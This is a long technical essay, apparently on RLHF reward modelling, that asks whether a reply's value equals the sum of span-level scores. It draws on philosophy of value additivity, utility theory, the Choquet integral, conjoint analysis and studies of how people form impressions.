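|---|---|---|
| "No, never mix them." | 3 | 1.75 |
| "Yes, that works well." | 0 | 0.25 |

The same remark lowers one reply's average and raises the other's. This reversal comes from the change in length. If every reply had the same number of sentences, the average would be the sum divided by a constant.

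Order can cause problems even if each sentence has a separate score for each position. Suppose every reply contains an answer, an explanation and a warning, in some order, and the judge cares only that the explanation comes directly after the answer.

| Order | Score | Order | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, explanation, warning | 2 | Explanation, answer, warning | 1 |
| Warning, answer, explanation | 2 | Answer, warning, explanation | 1 |
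| Explanation, warning, answer | 1 | Warning, explanation, answer | 1 |

The three orders on the left use each sentence once in each position, and so do the three on the right. If each sentence's score depends only on the sentence and its position, both sides therefore have the same total. But the judge prefers the left reply in the top two rows and is indifferent in the bottom row, so the left side would need a higher total. No rescaling removes this conflict, because the argument uses only the judge's preference order.

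### Organic wholes and the additive fallacy

Philosophers have long debated the same problem. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore warned against assuming that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts, and he used the term "organic unities" for wholes whose value differs from that sum. Brown (2020) gives everyday examples in *The Significance of Value Additivity*. Tasty ingredients can make a disgusting dish, and a team of mediocre footballers who play well together can beat a team of brilliant individualists.

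Moore thought that a part has the same value in every whole, and that the whole can have value beyond that of its parts. On this view, a sentence could have the same value in every reply even though the values of the sentences don't add up to the value of the reply.

In *The additive fallacy*, Kagan (1988) attacked a common way of working out how much a factor matters. A well-known example is James Rachels's comparison of two men who each want an inheritance. One drowns his young cousin in the bath, and the other watches his cousin slip and drown. The two men seem equally bad, so Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die.

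Kagan objects that the comparison covers only one pair of cases. To conclude that the difference between killing and letting die never matters, one has to assume that a factor has the same effect everywhere, as a term in a sum does. If factors multiply or interact in some other way, a difference that has no effect in one case can have a large effect in another.

A preference pair whose responses differ in one span is a contrast of this kind. Suppose 73% of judges prefer "No" with the warning to "No" without it. The log-odds are about 1, but they measure only what the warning adds after "No", so they don't justify giving it a reward of 1 wherever it appears. Similarly, if judges don't care about the warning after "Yes", that doesn't show that warnings are worthless.

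Averaging over many pairs gives a span's main effect, which depends on the mix of replies in the data. If the warning is worth 1 after "No" and 0 after "Yes", it is worth 0.9 on average when 90% of replies say "No" and 0.5 when half do. Training changes that mix, so a span reward that was right on average at the start can become wrong.

*A dilemma for reasons additivity* quotes the view that additivity is "intuitive, workable, and theoretically straightforward". Additivity also fits the experience of weighing conflicting considerations, and it would explain why contrasts between cases seem informative. These points make a sum a reasonable first guess, but they are weak evidence against interactions, because considerations that interact can also conflict.

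Defining the factors more finely can also restore the sum. If a warning after a correct answer and a warning after a wrong answer count as different factors, each can have a fixed weight. The factors then include context, much as prefix-dependent rewards do, so a warning no longer has one value that applies in every reply.

Brown instead limits the question, arguing that additivity is significant only where, roughly, parts and wholes can exist independently. We can ask what "No, never mix them." is worth on its own because it is a complete reply, but the token "cod" has no such separate value for a total to contradict. This offers little help with span rewards, because the same token occurs in many responses and a self-contained score has to work in all of them. A sum can therefore still be wrong about the token.

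Kagan's argument also allows for learning from many contrasts. If the warning adds about the same amount after several different answers and explanations, we can reasonably expect a similar effect after a new answer and explanation. That inference rests on evidence of independence, which a single pair can't provide.

### Sums over neighbouring spans

If a plain sum fails, a span reward can depend on a little context instead of the whole prefix. The simplest version uses only the previous span:

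$$U(x) = \sum_{i=2}^{n} f_i(x_i, x_{i-1}).$$

For a reply with three slots, the total is one score for the answer and explanation together, plus another for the explanation and warning together. This handles the judge who wants the explanation directly after the answer, by giving a point to that pair of neighbours, and it also handles contradictions between neighbours.

Qin and Rommeswinkel (2017), in *Conditionally additive utility representations*, worked out when a ranking has this form. (A later version appeared as *Quasi-separable preferences* (2024).) Their main examples are about spending over time, where last year's consumption can change how much a person enjoys this year's. The theorem requires a continuous ranking and connected sets of versions, as Debreu's does. It also requires three things for every span between the first and the last:

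- *Conditional independence.* With that span held fixed, the ranking of what comes before it doesn't depend on what comes after it, and vice versa.
- *Relevance.* With that span held fixed, both what comes before and what comes after still matter to the judge.
- *The generalised Reidemeister condition.* The trade-offs around one version of the span must be consistent with those around another.

To see what the Reidemeister condition requires, take two explanations, $e$ and $d$. Let $a,a',b,b'$ be answers and $w,w',v,v'$ warnings. If

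$$(a,e,w)\sim(b,d,v),\quad (a',e,w)\sim(b',d,v),\quad (a,e,w')\sim(b,d,v'),$$

then $(a',e,w')\sim(b',d,v')$. In other words, if changing the answer has the same effect next to either explanation, and so does changing the warning, then changing both must also have the same effect.

Conditional independence alone doesn't guarantee that one sum will rank all replies correctly. Suppose answer and warning scores are nonnegative. A reply with explanation $e$ is worth the sum of its two scores, and a reply with explanation $d$ is worth the square of that sum. A sum correctly ranks replies that share an explanation.

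| | With explanation e | With explanation d |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 + 2 = 4 | (1 + 1)² = 4 |
| Better answer | 7 + 2 = 9 | (2 + 1)² = 9 |
| Better warning | 2 + 7 = 9 | (1 + 2)² = 9 |
| Both | 7 + 7 = 14 | (2 + 2)² = 16 |

The first three rows tie and the last doesn't, so no single sum over neighbouring spans fits both explanations. Qin and Rommeswinkel give $(f(x)+g(y))h(z)$, where $z$ is the middle component, as an example of a ranking that the condition excludes. This is a slip, because the expression expands to $f(x)h(z)+g(y)h(z)$, which has the permitted form.

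The middle span can have finitely many versions if the replies built around different versions overlap in value. This makes the theorem slightly easier to apply to text, though the spans on either side must still vary continuously.

For training on expected reward, a condition on gambles gives the same kind of decomposition without requiring continuity. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 1995) uses conditional additive independence, which applies Fishburn's condition on gambles to the answer and the warning while holding the explanation fixed. The utility then has the form $f(\text{answer},\text{explanation}) + g(\text{explanation},\text{warning})$.

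This form fails when a span's value depends on spans earlier than the one just before it. The examiner who gives no credit for anything after "Yes" violates conditional independence, because the value of the warning depends on the answer whatever the explanation is. Qin and Rommeswinkel note that each term can include more than one earlier component if the independence conditions are changed to match. If enough earlier components are included, each term depends on the whole prefix.

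### Overlapping groups of spans

Interacting spans needn't be neighbours. Fishburn (1967), in *Interdependence and Additivity in Multivariate, Unidimensional Expected Utility Theory*, introduced a more general form, which Bacchus and Grove later named generalised additive independence. Choose any groups of slots, which may overlap, and give each group $S$ a score that depends only on the spans $x_S$ in it:

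$$U(x) = \sum_S u_S(x_S).$$

A utility has this form if and only if the judge is indifferent between any two gambles that give every group the same distribution of contents. If each group is a single slot, this condition is additive independence. If one group contains every slot, every utility satisfies the condition.

Bacchus and Grove show that a graph can help find the groups. The graph has a point for each slot, and two slots are linked if the judge cares about the correlation between them when all other slots are fixed. The utility is then a sum with one term for each fully linked group that isn't part of a larger one. These groups can be larger than necessary. If an answer, an explanation and a warning all interact in pairs, the graph is a triangle and gives one term for all three, even if three pairwise terms would be enough.

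To check that pairs are enough, we can measure the interaction between the answer and the explanation,

$$U(a,e,w) - U(a',e,w) - U(a,e',w) + U(a',e',w),$$

and see whether it is the same with every warning. If it always is, there is no three-way interaction.

Overlap makes the group scores hard to interpret. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2005) shows that value can "flow" between groups through a shared component. The two cases below adapt the paper's example to a reply whose explanation belongs to two groups. In both, the answer is "No" and the reply includes the warning.

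| Explanation | Score of answer and explanation | Score of explanation and warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine sentence | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Remark about cleaners | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Chlorine sentence, after shifting value | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Remark about cleaners, after shifting value | 10 | −2 | 8 |

Every total stays the same, but the scores for the answer and explanation have switched order. Neither set of scores represents what the judge thinks of those two spans together. For the same reason, the totals alone aren't enough to recover Moore's distinction between the value of a part and the extra value of the whole.

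A convention can make the scores unique. In *GAI Networks for Decision Making under Certainty*, Gonzales and Perny choose a reference version for each slot and set certain group scores to zero. For example, the score for the answer and explanation could be zero whenever the answer is "Better not.", whatever the explanation. If the groups form a tree and the versions are fine-grained enough to offset one another exactly, the scores are then unique except for the choice of unit. In this example, they measure each answer relative to "Better not.", so a different reference would give different scores.

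Braziunas and Boutilier (2007), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, use reference versions to make the questions easier. To learn about one group, they fix the slots outside it that share another group with any of its slots at their reference versions, which blocks the influence of the rest. A judge can then compare small parts of an option instead of complete options, but must still compare a few complete options to put the groups on a common scale.

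*On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (Grabisch and Labreuche, 2016) shows that if the versions of each span always rank in the same order, and no term involves more than two spans, the terms can be chosen so that they are never negative and never fall when a span improves. These conditions exclude the judge who dislikes contradictions, but they allow mild repetition.

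### Products

Multiplication needs far fewer numbers than a separate score for every pair. Write $s_i$ for what span $i$ adds to a baseline reply worth zero. The multiplicative form is

$$1 + kU = \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 + k s_i).$$

A single number, $k$, determines how improvements interact throughout the response. They reinforce one another when $k$ is positive and partly replace one another when it is negative. As $k$ approaches zero, the formula becomes a plain sum. The milder case of repetition, where each gas sentence adds 2 alone and both together add 2.5, fits exactly with $k=-0.375$.

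In Bacchus and Grove's example about health and wealth, being healthy but not wealthy is worth 2, being wealthy but not healthy is worth 1, and being both is worth 5. These values fit $k=1$ because $1+5=(1+2)(1+1)$. A person with these values prefers gambles with a higher chance of health, whether rich or poor.

In general, the utility is either additive or multiplicative if the judge's preferences between gambles over any group of spans don't depend on the spans held fixed outside the group. *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (Keeney, 1974) derives this result from only as many assumptions as there are components (here, spans), each about either trade-offs between two components or gambles over one. Checking only that preferences between gambles over each single span don't depend on the other spans guarantees just a multilinear form, which may need a separate constant for every group of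 spans.

A product can also cause problems when one factor becomes negative, because this reverses the judge's preferences about everything else. *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications* shows that a utility with neither an upper nor a lower bound must either be additive or allow such reversals. A product therefore suits bounded scores, such as the probability that a step is correct, better than rewards that can take any value.

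### The Choquet integral

The Choquet integral lets the weight of a span depend on how good the other spans are. First sort the span scores from lowest to highest, $f_{(1)} \le \dots \le f_{(n)}$, and set $f_{(0)}=0$. Then compute

$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (f_{(i)} - f_{(i-1)})\,\nu(A_i),$$

where $A_i$ is the group of slots that score at least $f_{(i)}$, and $\nu(A_i)$ is a weight for that group. The group of all slots has weight 1, and adding a slot to a group never lowers its weight.

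An example from Grabisch and Labreuche shows why this is useful. An examiner judges students on their marks in mathematics, physics and language, and wants every student to be good at a science. Physics therefore matters more than language for a student who is weak in mathematics, but less for one who is good at it. These weights produce this pattern: 0.45 each for mathematics and physics alone, 0.3 for language alone, 0.5 for both sciences together, and 0.9 for language with either science.

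| Mathematics, physics, language | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 40, 90, 60 | 40 + 20 × 0.9 + 30 × 0.45 | 71.5 |
| 40, 60, 90 | 40 + 20 × 0.9 + 30 × 0.3 | 67 |
| 80, 90, 60 | 60 + 20 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.45 | 74.5 |
| 80, 60, 90 | 60 + 20 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.3 | 81 |

The marks in physics and language are the same in both comparisons, but the preference reverses, so no plain sum could fit both preferences. The two sciences have a joint weight of only 0.5 because they partly replace each other, like two sentences that make the same point.

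Other weights turn the integral into a minimum, a maximum or a weighted sum. With the minimum, the worst span determines the score of the whole response. *Conjoint axiomatization of the Choquet integral for heterogeneous product sets* (Timonin, 2018) gives conditions under which a Choquet integral can represent a ranking. Improving one span must never make the response worse. The ranking must also behave like a sum among responses whose span scores fall in the same order, and trade-offs must be consistent across different orders. The integral can represent an examiner who ignores explanations after a wrong answer, but it can't represent contradiction or dilution, because in those cases improving a span can make the response worse.

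The Choquet integral also requires a stronger kind of comparison between spans. A plain sum lets each slot have its own zero point, but the Choquet integral sorts scores across slots, so those scores must be comparable. Timonin (2015), in *Axiomatization of the Choquet integral for 2-dimensional heterogeneous product sets*, proves that when there are two slots, the preference ranking alone determines these comparisons, unless a plain sum already fits.

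### Counting the numbers

The more interactions a form allows, the more numbers it takes to specify. Consider responses with ten spans, each with five possible versions.

| Form | Calculation | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 10 × 5 | 50 |
| Product | 50 + 1 | 51 |
| Sum over adjacent pairs | 9 × 25 | 225 |
| Choquet integral | 50 + 2¹⁰ − 2 | 1,072 |
| Sum over all pairs | 45 × 25 | 1,125 |
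| Separate score for every response | 5¹⁰ | 9,765,625 |

Some of these numbers are redundant, because value can shift between terms without changing any total. Without the redundancy, the plain sum has 41 numbers, the model with adjacent pairs has 185, and the model with all pairs has 761. With or without the redundant numbers, allowing neighbours to interact multiplies the count by four or five, and allowing every pair to interact multiplies it by about twenty.

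Scoring adjacent pairs of spans also keeps much of the convenience of a sum over single spans. A policy's expected reward depends only on how often each pair of neighbours occurs. One can find the best response by working along the text and keeping only the best beginning that ends in each version of the current span. This takes at most 225 steps, instead of a search through nearly ten million responses.

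If the spans are tokens, a table is impractical even for neighbouring pairs. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible pairs, most of which would never occur in a preference dataset. A neural network can estimate scores for unseen pairs from similar ones, but the scores then depend on both people's judgements and the network's estimates of which pairs are similar.

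## What have conjoint studies found about interactions?

Market researchers have faced a version of the same problem since the early 1970s. They can find out which products people prefer, but they also want to know how much each attribute contributes. In a conjoint study, they vary several attributes of a product at once and ask people to rate, rank or choose between complete products. They then give each version of each attribute a score, chosen so that the sums of the scores best account for the answers. These scores, called part-worths, correspond to self-contained span scores.

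Elrod, Louviere and Davey (1992), for example, asked students to judge rental apartments that differed in rent, distance from the university (about 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5 miles), number of bedrooms (one or two) and safety ("very safe" or "fairly safe"). The researchers inferred what a second bedroom was worth to the students from these judgements of whole apartments, without asking them directly.

### How additivity became an assumption

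The method takes its name from Luce and Tukey's theory of conjoint measurement, in which additivity is a hypothesis to test. Researchers were supposed to check conditions such as double cancellation before assigning numerical values. When they did, people's rankings generally violated at least one condition. The violations were small but consistent, and the theory had no rule for how many were enough to reject additivity.

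Practitioners kept the additive formula because it predicted choices well. Companies in the United States had commissioned more than 1,000 conjoint studies by 1980, according to Sanko's *Guidelines for Stated Preference Experiment Design* (2001). In *Conjoint Analysis in Marketing* (1990), Green and Srinivasan write that researchers usually estimate main effects and assume there are no interactions. They argue that adding up the main effects is likely to predict well even if people decide in a more complicated way.

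A model that predicts well can still fail the tests of its conditions. *Conjoint Analysis* compared these tests with quality of fit in experiments on preferences over three factors, where the candidate rules were a sum, $x+y+z$, and a rule with multiplication, $x(y+z)$. In a number of cases, the tests pointed to one rule and the fit pointed to the other.

Many commercial studies were too small to reveal a bad fit. Green and Srinivasan cite an industry survey in which the average study asked each person about 16 products, with eight attributes at three levels each. An additive model has to estimate 17 numbers from those 16 answers, two for each attribute and a constant, so it can fit almost any answers perfectly, even those of someone whose preferences involve many interactions.

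### Why a false model can predict better

Good predictions are also weak evidence for a sum, because a simple model can beat the true one when data are scarce. Green and Srinivasan give a formula for the expected squared error of model $m$ on new judgements, as a share of the variance in judgements:

$$\text{error} = (R_g^2 - R_m^2) + (1 - R_g^2)\left(1 + \frac{k}{n}\right).$$

Here $R_m^2$ is the share of the variance that the model explains, adjusted for its number of parameters, and $R_g^2$ is the same share for the most general model under consideration. The model has $k$ parameters, estimated from $n$ judgements. The first term is the error from leaving something out of the model, and the second grows with each parameter estimated from noisy data.

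Each of the 18 possible replies about bleach and vinegar combines one of three answers, one of three explanations and an optional warning. A sum has 6 parameters, including a constant, and a model with all pairwise interactions has 14. If the interactions are real, the larger model might explain 85% of the variance and the sum 80%.

| Judgements | Error of the sum | Error with interactions |
|---|---|---|
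| 18 (one judge) | 25.0% | 26.7% |
| 180 (ten judges with the same tastes) | 20.5% | 16.2% |

With one judge, the false model predicts slightly better. With ten, it predicts clearly worse, though nothing about the judges' preferences has changed.

Green and Srinivasan cite empirical evidence from 1984 that adding interactions often made predictions worse. They also mention work by Carmone and Green (1981) on a compromise in which the study is designed to measure a few selected interactions.

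Hagerty derived similar formulas in *The Cost of Simplifying Preference Models* (1986) and found that the best model depends on what is being predicted. Simpler models often predict an individual's preferences better, even when they are false. For market shares, the true model is much more likely to predict best, however complex it is. This is expected, because random errors in different people's scores partly cancel in the total, while an error in the form of the model may not. RLHF resembles the market-share case, since developers pool many people's judgements and want a reward that is right overall. But a neural network also has far more parameters to estimate than a marketing model.

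The choice of attributes matters too. Elrod and colleagues fitted seven models to their apartment data, some with interactions, and found that ratings-based and choice-based models both predicted the students' later choices well. Krieger, Green and Umesh (1998), in *Effect of Level of Disaggregation on Conjoint Cross Validations*, point out that all four apartment attributes were monotonic, meaning that practically everyone wants lower rent, a shorter trip, more space and more safety. Predictions about such attributes don't depend much on the exact weights. Krieger and colleagues cite simulations in which part-worths derived only from the order of the levels and the order of the attributes' importance correlated at 0.73 with the true ones.

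The choice of formula matters when each apartment is strong where the other is weak, since any sensible formula will pick one that is better in every respect. Green and Srinivasan discuss a 1989 study by Johnson, Meyer and Ghose, which suggests that additive models may predict these choices poorly if people follow rules that don't allow trade-offs, such as rejecting anything unsafe. Adding selected interactions largely fixed the problem. Green and Srinivasan are less worried, because many attributes can't all be strongly negatively correlated with one another. With six attributes, the average correlation between pairs can't be lower than −0.2. Two competent AI responses may still differ in this way, with one more thorough and the other clearer.

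### The 80% rule

A common argument for ignoring interactions is that main effects explain most of the variance anyway. The usual figures come from a 1988 book by Jordan Louviere. Sanko lists them as follows:

- Main effects often explain 80% or more of the variance in responses.
- Interactions between two attributes rarely explain more than 3 to 6%.
- Interactions between three attributes rarely explain more than 2 to 3%, and usually 0.5 to 1%.

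Hensher (1994), in *Stated preference analysis of travel choices*, repeats the first two figures. Neither gives the data behind them. The advice is still current, since Sawtooth Software's *Attribute Interactions*, a help page for a widely used survey program, attributes "the vast majority" of the variance to main effects.

The figures may well be right, but they are compatible with large interactions. Suppose a reply may contain either, both or neither of two sentences, and all four versions are equally common. The first sentence alone adds $a$ to the score, the second alone adds $b$, and the two together add $a+b+c$, where $c$ is the interaction. The average effect of the first sentence is then $a + c/2$, because the other sentence is present half the time. Each main effect therefore absorbs half of the interaction, and the main effects' share of the variance is

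$$\frac{(2a+c)^2+(2b+c)^2}{(2a+c)^2+(2b+c)^2+c^2}.$$

| What the judge rewards | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Main effects' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each sentence, with a bonus for both | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 95% |
| Only the two together | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 67% |
| Both or neither | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0% |

In the top row, each sentence is worth twice as much with the other as it is alone, but the interaction accounts for only 5% of the variance. In the middle row, neither sentence has any value alone, but main effects still explain two thirds of the variance. Main effects explain less when more sentences are needed. If all $n$ sentences are required and each is present half the time, main effects explain $n/(2^n-1)$ of the variance, which is 43% for three sentences and 27% for four.

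The multiplicative rule from *Conjoint Analysis* also looks nearly additive by this measure. If $x$ is 1 or 2 and $y$ and $z$ are each 0 or 1, main effects explain 92% of the variance in $x(y+z)$, even though raising $x$ has no effect when $y$ and $z$ are both 0.

Main effects can explain a high share of the variance in scores even when the preference between two explanations reverses with the answer. The judge who dislikes contradictions gave "No" a score of 5 with the chlorine sentence and 3.5 with the remark about household cleaners, and gave "Yes" 0 and 1, respectively. A sum of span-level rewards can't reproduce that ranking, but main effects explain 90% of the variance, nearly all of it due to the answer. The main effect of choosing the chlorine sentence over the other explanation is +0.25, the average of +1.5 after "No" and −1 after "Yes". A reward of 0.25 for that sentence would be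 too small after "No" and have the wrong sign after "Yes".

Yes-or-no judgements reveal even less. In *Probabilistic Subset Conjunction*, Kohli and Jedidi study people who accept an option if it meets some minimum number of criteria. For example, a judge may accept a response only if it contains both sentences. An additive score that gives one point per sentence, with a pass mark of 1.5, predicts this judge's verdicts perfectly. They show that when people make few errors, main effects and interactions can represent such a rule equally well. When people make more errors, a standard regression can fit the data well and still misrepresent how they decide.

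### Designs that can't detect interactions

Asking about every combination of attribute levels quickly becomes impractical, so researchers usually select a fraction of them. In Sanko's example with three two-level attributes, four of the eight combinations are enough to estimate all three main effects. Each level occurs twice and each pair of levels from different attributes occurs once, so the design looks balanced.

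We can apply this design to the judge who gives a reply 2 points if it stays in one language and 0 otherwise. The third attribute is whether the reply cites a source, which the judge doesn't care about.

| Source | Opening | Continuation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | English | French | 0 |
| Yes | French | English | 0 |
| No | English | English | 2 |
| No | French | French | 2 |

In a main-effects analysis, adding a source seems to lower the score by 2 points, and language seems to have no effect. Both conclusions are wrong, although they fit all four scores exactly. In these four replies, a source appears exactly when the languages differ, so the apparent effect of the source comes from the interaction between the languages. Scoring the other four possible replies would reveal the mistake.

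Hensher describes designs of this type as the most common in transport research. One of Hensher's examples reduces 32 combinations of travel times and costs to 8 by using two cost attributes in place of interactions between the times, which is safe only if those interactions are zero. Hensher considers this assumption very reasonable for many interactions, especially those among three or more attributes, but notes that these designs can't show whether unobserved interactions have biased the main effects.

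Simulations don't settle how much this matters, because the researcher decides what the simulated people want. Lusk and Norwood (2005) concluded that every design they tried gave unbiased estimates. Carson, Louviere and Wasi (2009) objected that this conclusion doesn't generalize beyond the simulated forms of preference.

Ordinary RLHF preference data can confound effects in the same way, even though they don't come from a balanced fraction of the possible combinations. If the model tended to cite sources in the responses where it switched languages, scoring each span on its own could penalize the citations for the language switch.

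### When differences between people look like interactions

Pooled data can also show interactions that no individual has. Suppose half of the judges care only about a source and the other half only about a warning. The feature a judge cares about adds 3 to that judge's log-odds and the other feature adds nothing, so every judge is additive.

| Comparison | Judges who want a source | Judges who want a warning | All judges |
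|---|---|---|---|
| Source preferred to neither | 95% | 50% | 73% |
| Warning preferred to neither | 50% | 95% | 73% |
| Both preferred to neither | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Both preferred to warning alone | 95% | 50% | 73% |

In the pooled data, the source and the warning each add about 1 to the log-odds. If these effects simply added together, 88% of judges would prefer the reply with both to the reply with neither, but 95% do. An analyst who compared every reply with the one with neither would report that the source and the warning reinforce each other.

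The last row avoids this mistake. The reply with a source wins 73% of the time whether or not both replies contain the warning. Any mix of additive Bradley-Terry judges would give equal percentages for the two pairs, as long as the same mix judges both, because whatever the two replies share cancels for each judge separately. If the percentage changes with the shared text, at least some of the judges aren't additive on the log-odds scale.

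Differences between people can also hide real interactions. If half of the judges like a joke only after a short answer and the other half like it only after a long one, the joke may win equally often after short and long answers.

Pooling matters more when tastes differ more. Krieger and colleagues asked 128 students about sporty cars that varied in make, colour, price, fuel economy, sound system and warranty. Predictions from models fitted separately to each student had an average correlation of about 0.7 with that student's later judgements. With a single model for all the students, the correlation was 0.40. The researchers attribute the contrast with the apartment study partly to attributes like colour, where people disagree about what is better.

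Sawtooth Software advises that most studies with separate scores for each person don't need interactions to fit well. This could be because some of the interactions in pooled data are really differences in taste between people, or because each person answers too few questions for an interaction to show up.

### One shape, two descriptions

Whether a preference is additive also depends on how one divides the object into parts. *Towards Understanding the Role of Interaction Effects in Visual Conjoint Analysis* (Sylcott, Michalek and Cagan, 2013) illustrates this with simulated people who like flat lines. Each line connects a left and a right endpoint, each at one of three heights. The simulated people saw three lines at a time and nearly always chose the flattest.

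Sylcott and colleagues first described each line by the heights of its two endpoints. A model that summed a separate score for each height predicted 39% of choices, no better than a model with no information about the lines. Adding interactions raised this to 77%, about as high as possible given the many ties. They then described the same lines by the height of the left endpoint and the line's steepness. With these attributes, a sum alone predicted 77% of choices, and adding interactions did not improve the predictions.

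The failed model showed a statistically significant preference for the middle height at both endpoints, although the simulated people had no such preference. A line with one end at the middle height can't be very steep, so it is flatter on average.

Similarly, a sum fits the one-language judge if we describe the continuation by whether it matches the opening, but the continuation's score then depends on the opening.

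In another simulation, respondents preferred nearly square vases. When they answered every possible question, all 12 interaction terms were statistically significant, but they were tiny and didn't improve predictions. In surveys of only 27 questions, including the interaction terms raised the average error in predicted market shares from 1% to 3%. A significant interaction may therefore be too small to matter, although a high variance share may also hide an important one.

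Sylcott and colleagues also tested 109 real people, who chose between outlines of cars that varied in ground clearance, body height, hood length and trunk length. The results were closer to the lines than to the vases. Of 24 interaction terms, seven were significant at the 5% level. For example, changing the hood from its middle length to one extreme added 0.48 to a car's score if the other features were at their middle settings, but subtracted 0.24 if the body height was at one of its extremes. (The standard errors are nearly 0.2, so the reversal itself is uncertain.)

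| Model of car shapes | Correct on new questions | Error in predicted shares | Gain in log-likelihood on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effects only | 47% | 16% | 12 |
| With pairwise interactions | 45% | 14% | 38 |

The gain in log-likelihood measures how much more probable a model made people's actual choices than random guessing did. The model with only main effects achieved about a third of the gain of the model with interactions, far from the 80% rule, though the two measures aren't strictly comparable. The model without interactions predicted a slightly higher proportion of choices correctly, but neither model predicted well. Both used one set of scores for all 109 people, so some of the apparent interactions may be differences in taste between people.

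### From apartments to AI responses

Green and Srinivasan say interactions may be important for sensory products, such as foods, drinks and personal care products, and for styling and aesthetics. A plausible reason is that people experience these things as a whole. Someone tasting soup judges the salt and cream together, whereas someone looking for an apartment can consider the rent, distance and safety one at a time.

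The usual survey format encourages people to judge each attribute separately. Green and Srinivasan report that most studies use cards with a terse description of each attribute, so the options are already divided up when the respondent sees them. A reader of an AI response gets continuous text and has to decide what its attributes are. Someone judging a reply about bleach might well check separately whether the answer is right, whether it explains the danger, and whether it says what to do. A poem or a letter of condolence is harder to judge part by part, so the evidence from apartments has little bearing on it.

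Even a judge who works from a list may not be additive over spans, because the items on the list are properties of the whole reply rather than spans within it. Suppose a judge gives 3 points for a correct answer and 2 for mentioning the toxic gas. The judge's scores are exactly additive over these two properties. But if either of two sentences can mention the gas, the second mention adds nothing. The two sentences together add 2 points, the same as either one alone, and main effects explain only 67% of the variance across the four combinations of including or omitting each sentence.

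Market researchers often merge attributes that are strongly correlated in real products into a single "superattribute". Treating the two gas sentences as one span would make the rewards additive again here, but a span has to be continuous text. If one sentence is in the explanation and the other is in the closing warning, the merged span also has to include everything between them.

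## Do people judge a text by adding up its parts?

People often don't judge a text by adding up its parts. In experiments with short descriptions, their judgements look more like an average of the parts than a sum, and they give bad parts extra weight. The descriptions are only a few words long, but people have to combine the words into a single impression, as they do when they read an AI response.

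From the early 1960s, the psychologist Norman Anderson asked people how much they would like a person described by adjectives such as "trustworthy", "solemn" or "mean". The averaging rule says that the rating is

$$R = \frac{w_0s_0 + \sum_i w_i s_i}{w_0 + \sum_i w_i},$$

where $s_i$ is the likableness of adjective $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. The terms $s_0$ and $w_0$ stand for the impression that people start with before they know anything about the person.

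Suppose the scale runs from 1 to 9, all weights are equal and the starting impression is a neutral 5. A very good adjective has a value of 9 and a mildly good one 6.

| Description | Sum of points above neutral | Average, including the starting impression |
|---|---|---|
| Two very good adjectives | 8 | 7.7 |
| Two very good, two mildly good | 10 | 7.0 |
| Four very good adjectives | 16 | 8.2 |

When a description already contains very good adjectives, two more improve the impression whether people add or average. (In the average, they reduce the influence of the neutral starting point.) Two mildly good adjectives would improve it only if people add. With fixed weights, a test can distinguish the two rules only by varying the number of adjectives. Birnbaum (1974), in *The Nonadditivity of Personality Impressions*, reports that such tests favoured averaging, under which a weak sentence can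 lower the overall judgment of a strong reply.

People don't always average, though. In another experiment, people learned something very good or very bad about a person and then something milder of the same kind, and 65% of their responses were consistent with adding. Whether people add or average can also depend on what the parts belong to. *Adding and Averaging Effects in Impression Formation* describes people judging economic status from sets of incomes. Their ratings followed the sum when the incomes belonged to one person or one family, and the mean when they belonged to members of a group. A reader might similarly add up the suggestions in a list of gift ideas but average the sentences in a letter of condolence.

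### Bad traits count for more

Averaging with fixed weights also turned out to be wrong. Birnbaum asked 300 students to rate people described by two adjectives each. Every student rated all 25 pairings of five adjectives with five others, ranging from very bad to very good. Under a sum or a fixed-weight average, improving one adjective should raise the rating by the same amount whatever the other adjective is. Instead, it raised the rating more when the other adjective was better. For each of three sets of adjectives, 88 or 89% of the students showed this pattern.

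The interaction made up only 5% of the variance in ratings, and rescaling the ratings removed most of it. Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky had argued in *Foundations of Measurement* that an interaction that disappears under rescaling comes from the rating scale rather than from people's impressions. One point near the top of the scale might stand for a smaller difference in feeling than one point near the bottom.

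To settle this, Birnbaum asked another 195 students to rate how much more they would like one person than another, with each person described by two adjectives. The table gives some of the average ratings as distances from the answer "like both equally".

| Change in one trait | When the other trait is bad | When the other trait is good |
|---|---|---|
| Phony to sincere | 1.31 (mean) | 2.42 (trustworthy) |
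| Deceitful to honest | 1.26 (cruel) | 2.89 (dependable) |
| Malicious to loyal | 1.37 (obnoxious) | 2.58 (understanding) |

If impressions were sums, the two numbers in each row would be equal. This would be true however students converted felt differences into ratings, as long as they gave higher ratings to differences that felt larger. Of the 195 students, 170 gave more answers in the direction of the interaction than against it, and 12 did the reverse. So the interaction is real, even though a sum could rank most of the descriptions correctly.

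A correct ranking isn't enough for training on expected reward, though, because the size of the gaps between rewards also matters. If the students' ratings measure those gaps, a fixed reward for "loyal" would be too large when the word is paired with "obnoxious" and too small when it is paired with "understanding".

One formula that describes these judgements gives the worse item more weight:

$$R = \tfrac12(s_1+s_2) + \omega\,|s_1-s_2|, \qquad \omega < 0.$$

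At $\omega = -\tfrac12$ only the worse item counts. At $\omega = -\tfrac16$ the worse item has twice the weight of the better one, so each change in the table would be about twice as large in the right-hand column as in the left. The formula is a Choquet integral for two items. In the first experiment, the extra parameter accounted for about 80% of the variance that fixed-weight averaging left unexplained. Birnbaum (1972) had found a similar effect in *Morality Judgments*, where people rated the morality of two bad acts together, such as pocketing a waitress's tip and poisoning a neighbour's dog. There the formula accounted for more than half of the unexplained variance.

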